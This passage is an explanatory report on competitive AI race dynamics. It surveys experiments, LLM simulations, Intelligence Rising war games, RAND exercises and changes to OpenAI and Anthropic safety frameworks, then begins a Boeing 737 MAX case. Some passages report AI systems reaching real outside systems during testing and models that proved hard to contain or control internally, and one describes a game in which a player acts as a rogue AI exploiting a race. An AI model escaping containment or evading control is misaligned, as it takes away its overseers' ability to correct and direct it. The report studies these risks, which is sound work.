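After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. A search like this is more likely to find chance patterns than a test planned in advance, so its results need confirmation.

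Players' clearest tendency was to follow their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of an unsafe choice from 50 to 70 percent. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this link was weaker.

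Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). When a player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

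The effect of the rival's choice is also smaller in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. If a player's own previous choice was safe, a rival's unsafe choice raises the player's odds of choosing unsafely by only about a third, and this effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to play unsafely anyway. All the analyses leave most of the variation between choices unexplained.

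The risk level may have had some effect at the low end. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent maximum after seeing the first results, and people who played with it were unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up more than two thirds of the 10 percent group but less than a quarter of the 60 percent group.

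The experiment provides some evidence about how people behave once they are already racing. Because every participant had a rival, it cannot show how much less careful competition made them. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without rivals.

The game also put only the unsafe player's own earnings at risk, whereas a shared catastrophe would hurt the careful player too. People might take fewer risks if a stranger would also suffer, or they might take more because their own caution would no longer protect them. Tan's model predicts that the size of a shared catastrophe would not affect who wants to go first. Repeating the experiment with setbacks of different sizes that hit both players would test this prediction cheaply.

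### Language models in the same race

Language models could play thousands of these races at little cost, which would be useful if they played like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model also kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people used every pattern of play the researchers identified.

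GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54 percent of the time, about as often as people, but it hardly reacted to its rival. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's choices from the state of the race. The rival's last choice made up 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

The models did respond strongly to instructions. Pham and colleagues described a company's executive to them as one of six types, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious type to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their unsafe play. If a developer let AI agents make its safety decisions, those decisions might depend heavily on how it described the agents' role.

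In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, a pattern that resembles a fear of falling behind. When instructed to like risk, it made them more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because unsafe moves are faster, so players that make many of them end up in the lead. The same problem makes it harder to infer from the human data how being ahead affects people.

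It is also doubtful that the models understood the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

Qwen's choices also depended on how the game was described, even when the game itself stayed the same. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories about the race. When P meant safe, the story changed the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, it made no difference. Larger models may well understand the game better, but until they are tested the same way, their moves are weak evidence of how they weigh safety against speed, and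 even weaker evidence of how companies do.

Standard game theory does not predict the human players well either. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. With their main settings, the simulated players were unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, while people were unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The simulation matches people's behavior more closely only if its players barely respond to payoffs and switch strategies at random more often.

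### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games are much less controlled than experiments, but they can represent a richer situation. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game by researchers in Britain and the United States, teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, choose policies and invest in AI research, and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, including whether a finished AGI is safe, often using dice. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

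Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, summarised 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies usually raced each other. They told governments how important safety was, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Some ignored it until AGI was close and then hurried to catch up, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

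In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy AGI the choice to wait. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many players knew a lot about AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about it is common. This could mean that a race makes even worried people hurry, or that worried people believe AI companies are reckless and play them that way.

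Several teams often reached AGI on the final turn. Each system then needed its own dice roll, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. The 2013 model does not include this danger. But the game's rules also make joint finishes more likely, since a published breakthrough helps every team and the facilitator can announce a breakthrough that no team has made.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Governments did most of the spying, though companies spied too. Often one side was ahead in AI and the other in hacking, so the side behind in AI could steal the leader's system. Some careful teams learned only near the end that a rival had taken their work.

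Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. As with the unilateralist's curse, it takes only one of several teams, so this can happen even if the teams aren't especially dishonest. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation, often with a pause in development before anyone reached AGI.

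In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader, by hacking or with military force, to stop it from reaching AGI. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Good safety work did not prevent these attacks, because the runner-up feared living under a rival's AGI even if it worked as intended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that rivals need an agreement protecting each other's autonomy before either builds AGI.

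### How much of this did the designers put in?

The people who summarised these games had also designed and run them. A facilitator filled in a record afterwards for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the summary depends on memory. Three facilitators listed their impressions separately and then grouped them together, but they had discussed the games with each other for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn readers to keep all of this in mind.

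The game's rules partly create the race. The designers built the game so that companies would run ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Players also have targets to reach by the end of the afternoon. A team that waits on the final turn may lose, whereas a real company would still exist after a three-month delay. This weakens the finding that nobody delayed, though they were free to.

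Facilitators also have a lot of influence over how a game goes. In a Paris game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that they had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. This is a reasonable judgement, but another moderator might not have imposed that consequence.

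Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play the game, because it would help them realise that some coordination on AI development is necessary. A game can teach this well and still be poor evidence that it is true. The game's most useful results are probably the ones its rules did not require, such as the gap between what companies said about safety and what they spent on it.

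Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and both governments as more responsible than the companies. The portrayals of China call for similar caution, because most games took place in Europe or the United States and the facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

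### Exercises about the arrival of AGI

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises in which participants advise the US president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

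Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

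This agrees with the RAND game theory described earlier, in which a larger first-mover advantage makes acceleration more attractive. The participants' decisions also depended heavily on beliefs they had no time to check. They had to judge whether China's deadline was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI, and the company had an obvious interest in convincing them that it did. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

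These exercises have no control group. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage, so that belief may not have caused their advice. Everyone played an American adviser and the scenario fixed China's actions, so the exercise can show how a government might persuade itself to race, but not how China would respond.

RAND has since run enough games to produce better evidence. Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND could give half the groups a rival three months behind and the other half a rival a year behind, and keep everything else the same. A difference in the groups' advice would then be evidence about the effect of a close race.

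The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, runs a game in which one player is the AI itself. The researcher Steven Adler described taking this role in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. Each half-hour round covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable, including at training better AI. The AI can have its own plans, something the other games mostly leave to the facilitator's dice. But Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than his. People can therefore use the game to see how a rogue AI might exploit a race between its makers, but not to learn how well that would work.

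### What carries over to real companies

The experiment has clear rules and a record of every choice, but its players had little to lose and no expertise. The war games have better-informed players and more realistic options, but so many things change at once that it is hard to tell what caused a given outcome.

| Study | Players | What the designers controlled | What a careless player could lose |
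|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | 338 online volunteers | Payoffs, information and maximum risk | Its own earnings, a few pounds |
| Pham and colleagues | Language models | The same, plus the wording and the number of players | Nothing real |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Groups with some AI expertise in at least 39 of 43 games | Roles, resources and the path of technology, with a facilitator judging the rest | The game, for everyone |
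| Predd and colleagues | Advisers to a fictional US president | The crisis and the rival's behaviour | Nothing within the exercise |

The result most likely to carry over to AI companies is that people respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming less careful themselves. This happens even among strangers with no reason to dislike each other, and it fits the models in which a developer does better by racing if its rival races. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A company has lawyers, customers and a reputation, and its decisions pass through many people, some of whom may object or resign, all of which could make it more careful than a volunteer with £2 at stake. But a company may also have investors waiting for a product, which could make it less careful.

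Real companies also know less about each other than the volunteers did. After every round, each volunteer saw whether the other had been safe. A company rarely knows what tests a rival has skipped, especially if the rival uses its system only internally. It may react to rumours of carelessness, and a false rumour could start the same cycle as a true one. Intelligence Rising does include secrets, but the summary of its games cannot show how much the secrets alone affected what happened.

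### Does the danger come from laggards or leaders?

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment suggests that competitors become reckless when they fall behind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, when every team knows its own and its rivals' capabilities, the runner-up deploys nothing, and any disaster comes from the leader giving up safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

The rules explain much of this difference. Each team in the model chooses its safety only once, while a player who falls behind in the experiment has more rounds in which to catch up. Only winners suffer setbacks, so a player who is behind also loses nothing by taking risks unless they go on to win. A player with no hope of winning earns more from each round by being unsafe, which may explain some of the recklessness of those behind.

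Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with contests in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win. It makes sense for a losing team to send its goalkeeper forward in the last minute if a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, and a company that expects to be worthless if it comes second may see its position in the same way.

But the accidents in the experiment still happen to winners. Pham and colleagues found that human winners had chosen unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are faster. A laggard that takes risks and stays behind does no damage in this game. If it catches up, it becomes the leader with a more dangerous system than the player it overtook, so the same company can be a reckless laggard at first and an unsafe leader later.

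The two accounts disagree about a rival that is far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a long enough lead can be completely safe, and the laggard no longer matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also predicts that a laggard with little hope of winning will wait. The experiment cannot settle this, because its analysis assumes that every further step behind has the same effect, and its rules give players with no hope of winning no reason to be careful. A real company that is a year behind might still deploy a system capable of causing a catastrophe. A long lead would then give the leader time to test its own system, but it would not protect anyone from the laggard's.

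In Intelligence Rising, the leader refused to wait and the runner-up tried to steal or destroy the leader's system, often in the same game. A race is probably most dangerous when the gap is closing, because the leader then has a reason to skip tests just as the laggard begins to think that skipping them could win the race.

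## What AI developers have done under competition

AI companies have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and some publish the safety rules they intend to follow, with dates and reasons for each change. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules so that their precautions may depend on what other developers do.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and to have them during development as well for a Critical model.

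The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is that such a system would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If attackers can get dangerous help elsewhere, refusing to help them protects fewer people.

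OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats most of these conditions. According to the framework, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

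The conditions are sensible for one company, but they work less well if several companies adopt them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer's model gives attackers a 50 percent chance of success, and a careful developer that loosens its safeguards gives them an independent 10 percent chance. The attackers' overall chance rises from 50 to 55 percent, which the careful developer may reasonably call a small increase. If three careful developers reason this way, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 64 percent. The conditions also require a developer to stay more protective than its rival, but they don't specify by how much.

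Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception the day after OpenAI announced it. In his long critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that other developers did some of the things he objected to, but he did not accept this as an excuse.

The exception is probably still in force. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A few months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat, which looks much like the situation the exception describes. Whether the release qualifies depends on whether OpenAI judges GLM-5.3's hacking ability to be High.

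Rivals can also influence OpenAI without the exception, because its internal safety group routinely considers how much risk other companies' models already create when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pausing alone.

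Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2025, Karnofsky gave much the same argument for staying competitive.

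Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and said so in writing. In the race models, such an expectation is enough to make a developer lower its precautions.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its February announcement. It said that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

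The last reason was that some of the protections might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's highest standard for guarding model weights, which RAND called "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals would face the same obstacle but could wait for that help, which a company in a race may feel unable to do.

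According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post whose writer stresses that the views are not Anthropic's, points out that Anthropic warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless others are not delaying". I think most people would read it as the commenter does, and rivals deciding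 whether to hold back will go by that reading.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
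| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak precautions | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the other promises do not cover |

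The last row describes the rogue actor, the case in which Anthropic keeps the most freedom to continue. The first row resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be.

The first promise may already matter. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Whether it must now delay depends largely on whether it has clear evidence about its competitors. Companies keep their best models in-house for the first months, so a leader can seldom be sure how far ahead it is. The promise will bind less often when companies know less about each other.

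### Other developers' conditions

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a similar condition. The company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, because they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations had them. Meta's framework of the same month instead based its test on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, Meta's model counts as less dangerous if a rival has a comparable one, whether or not the rival was careless.

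Semafor reported in 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The Chinese developer Z.ai defended its release of GLM-5.3 without mentioning what competitors were doing.

Conditions like these make it easier for developers to adopt restraints together, but also to relax them together. A developer that promises to be careful only if the others are careful cannot be exploited, but if each developer suspects the rest, none of the promises takes effect. The same thing happens to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when trust is low.

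### Time for testing

Companies publish far more about what they test than about how long the testing takes. Anthropic's changelog records one change to its schedule. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That explanation is plausible, but a company that only wanted fewer interruptions could have given the same one.

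OpenAI moved towards automated tests in April 2025. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, described the purpose as speeding up product development. Both descriptions may be accurate, since tests that keep up with faster development also avoid delaying it.

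Testing can fall behind model releases even if no company spends less time on it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. If a trial takes six months and a company releases a model every three, the tested model is two generations old when the trial ends. A developer with no competitors would have the same problem if it released models as quickly, so competition is responsible only to the extent that it speeds up releases.

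On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have hacking ability at the Critical level, the company's most dangerous category. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI had begun testing before 7 August, and it strengthened its monitoring and security before the release. Four weeks is a short time to prepare safeguards for hacking ability at that level, but the dates alone cannot establish whether the safeguards were inadequate or whether OpenAI would have taken longer without rivals.

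### What competition keeps secret

Rivalry has a clearer effect on what companies publish. The testing organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

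This is one of the few cases in which a developer named its competitors as the reason for telling the public less. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic's reason also has some merit on safety grounds, because a method for speeding up AI research would help careless developers too. Gan argues instead for publishing capability findings, but that argument depends on every lab doing so, because a lab that published alone would mostly help its rivals.

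The secrecy still leaves the public worse off. In a separate review in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers of the report could not have discovered this, because the evidence was inside the company.

Anthropic publishes such reports every three to six months. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic says will help it be more thorough. If progress has doubled in speed, those 30 days contain as much progress as 60 days did before. Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers nearly complete versions in certain circumstances and asks them to judge the redactions publicly.

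In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident involving its AI agents. The report did not single out competition as the reason. A company might stay silent to protect its position against rivals, but it might also do so to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, or because it had not yet understood what happened.

### Models that only their makers use

Public releases are a poor guide to how capable the leading systems are. On 8 September 2026, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

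AI developers also use such models in their own research. OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 AI agent workdays for every human workday. By that count, agents supplied about three quarters of all workdays, though an agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's. At Anthropic, Claude led an estimated 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Models made this estimate by rating the work, as Anthropic explained in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

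A growing gap between a company's internal and public models can reflect restraint, racing, or both. The company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, and may also use that model to build the next one faster. OpenAI's framework covers some internal systems, including agents that represent a substantial increase in capability, so on paper, withholding a model from customers does not by itself exempt it from safeguards.

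Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

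### What insiders say about the race

Several insiders have blamed competition directly. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he believed it was trying its best.

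The two men agree about the danger but seem to disagree about who is to blame. A company might move too fast because its rivals do, even if it is trying its best, or because its leaders are overconfident. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from Coxon's statement alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a similar admission while staying in his job. He wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that 1,134 staff of AI companies, including OpenAI, had backed an earlier call in July.

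These statements don't show how common the worry is. People who resign or sign letters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the November Axios report gives no number for the "many" employees who think their strongest models are too unsafe to release. A survey of all technical staff would be better evidence, especially if it asked for facts. Asking whether an employee's team has shortened a safety test in the past six months, and what reason the manager gave, would be more useful than asking whether the company is racing.

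Statements by executives need another kind of caution. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Talk of a dangerous race can also impress investors by making the product sound powerful. Coxon had less to gain because he was giving up his job.

### Pauses and withheld models

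Developers have also shown restraint, sometimes at the cost of revenue. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, giving up sales to everyone else.

During 2026, models from several companies reached real outside systems during testing. After one such incident in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

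OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August. Smaller runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the cases it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning in which capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work requires.

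*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety as it slowed training. Constantin describes another pause, when in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no competitor can risk stopping. In the games of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, no team ever chose to wait. But OpenAI's sacrifice was probably modest. Two weeks is about 15 percent of the three months by which the best open-weight model trailed the best public ones in December, and a partial pause slows development less than a full one. OpenAI had also promised in its framework to have extra safeguards while developing a Critical model, and it had just suffered a public embarrassment.

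Another possible motive, unrelated to safety, is a shortage of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company without enough chips to do everything at once gives up less by delaying a large training run. However, the shortage came after the August pause, so it explains at most the later caution.

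### Proposals to slow down together

Since September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for pacing across the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in an essay. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals was possible, according to Siddiqui. Altman also backed independent auditors but said that pacing does not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI also called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

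On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. In both Tan's model and the RAND game, racing is the better choice for a side that expects, as Bessent does, that its rival won't pause.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed industry limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). The model assigns a probability p to each word, or fragment of a word, that comes next in a text. The loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If a better model gives it 1/7, the loss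 falls to 1.95 and the perplexity to 7.

Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would promise not to go below a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and argued for shared rules so that cautious developers would not be left behind. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

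Constantin notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until those details are settled, developers can promise to respect limits without giving anything up. A common limit could also benefit the leading developer, since rivals could not overtake it while everyone waited at the limit. That would be no reason to reject the proposal if it made everyone safer, but developers that are behind may suspect the leader's motives.

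In its reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic offered to work on shared measures and published its own loss figures, which companies rarely disclose. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. Loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, so a developer that had reached the limit could still use that later stage to make its models more capable. The limit might then change how developers race without slowing them down.

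So far the two companies have exchanged data and criticism, which lets each see a little of the other's progress, but neither has accepted a limit. Anthropic's rivals would see more under its plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and would report incidents, so rivals would not have to rely on figures that Anthropic chose to publish.

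### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

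The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing what it will have to check. A strict standard could fix this later, but a weak one would leave each auditor checking little more than the company's own rules.

The Accord could narrow the differences in precautions among American developers, but by Gan's reasoning it would not make them hurry less. It also includes no Chinese developer, and Bessent gave Chinese competition as the reason for refusing to pause.

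### Did competition cause these changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic both name competitors as a reason for weakening or qualifying their commitments. This is good evidence that they were thinking about competition, but weaker evidence that competition caused the changes, because a company looks better blaming its rivals than saying it found the old rule inconvenient. Similarly, a company that pauses gains credit by saying how much the pause hurt it against competitors.

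Competition intensified between 2023 and 2026, but over the same period models became far more capable, the companies grew and the US government's attitude shifted. A company that loosened a rule in 2026 was responding to all of these changes, so the timing doesn't show that competition was the cause. There are only a handful of developers, each with one or two major policy changes, which is too few for any statistical method to separate the causes.

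Anthropic's changelog also includes policy changes that the company did not attribute to competition. In May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of people its current security standard must stop, arguing that its models were not yet dangerous enough to warrant the protection. In April 2026 it tightened oversight by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews. The first change reduced the work the policy required, while the second added to it. Considering only the February 2026 rewrite would therefore exaggerate how much competition shaped the policy.

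Rivalry can also spread precautions. Anthropic, which had hoped for a "race to the top", says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that governments later drew on these frameworks for laws. The companies may simply have been reacting to the same new technology, but this sequence of events is no weaker as evidence than those people cite for a race to the bottom.

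The best way to isolate the effect of competition would be to compare a company's conduct just before and just after a rival's surprise release, when the company's models, its staff and the law have hardly changed. If the company shortened its planned tests within days, competition would be the likely cause. Companies have the records needed for this comparison, including test schedules, planned release dates and messages changing those dates. Auditors under the Accord could ask for them.

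OpenAI's use of its exception would also be on public record, since the company must announce any safeguard it lowers because of a rival. The announcement would link a specific reduction in safeguards to a specific competitor. The lack of an announcement would be much weaker evidence that competition had no effect, because OpenAI's safety group already considers rivals' models when it decides how much protection is enough.

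## Past cases of rushed and unilateral deployment

After serious accidents in other industries, investigators have sometimes obtained the kind of internal records that AI companies keep private. With these records, they can trace how a rival's move changed a company's decisions, who warned against those decisions and how managers replied.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but it quotes documents to support most of its claims.

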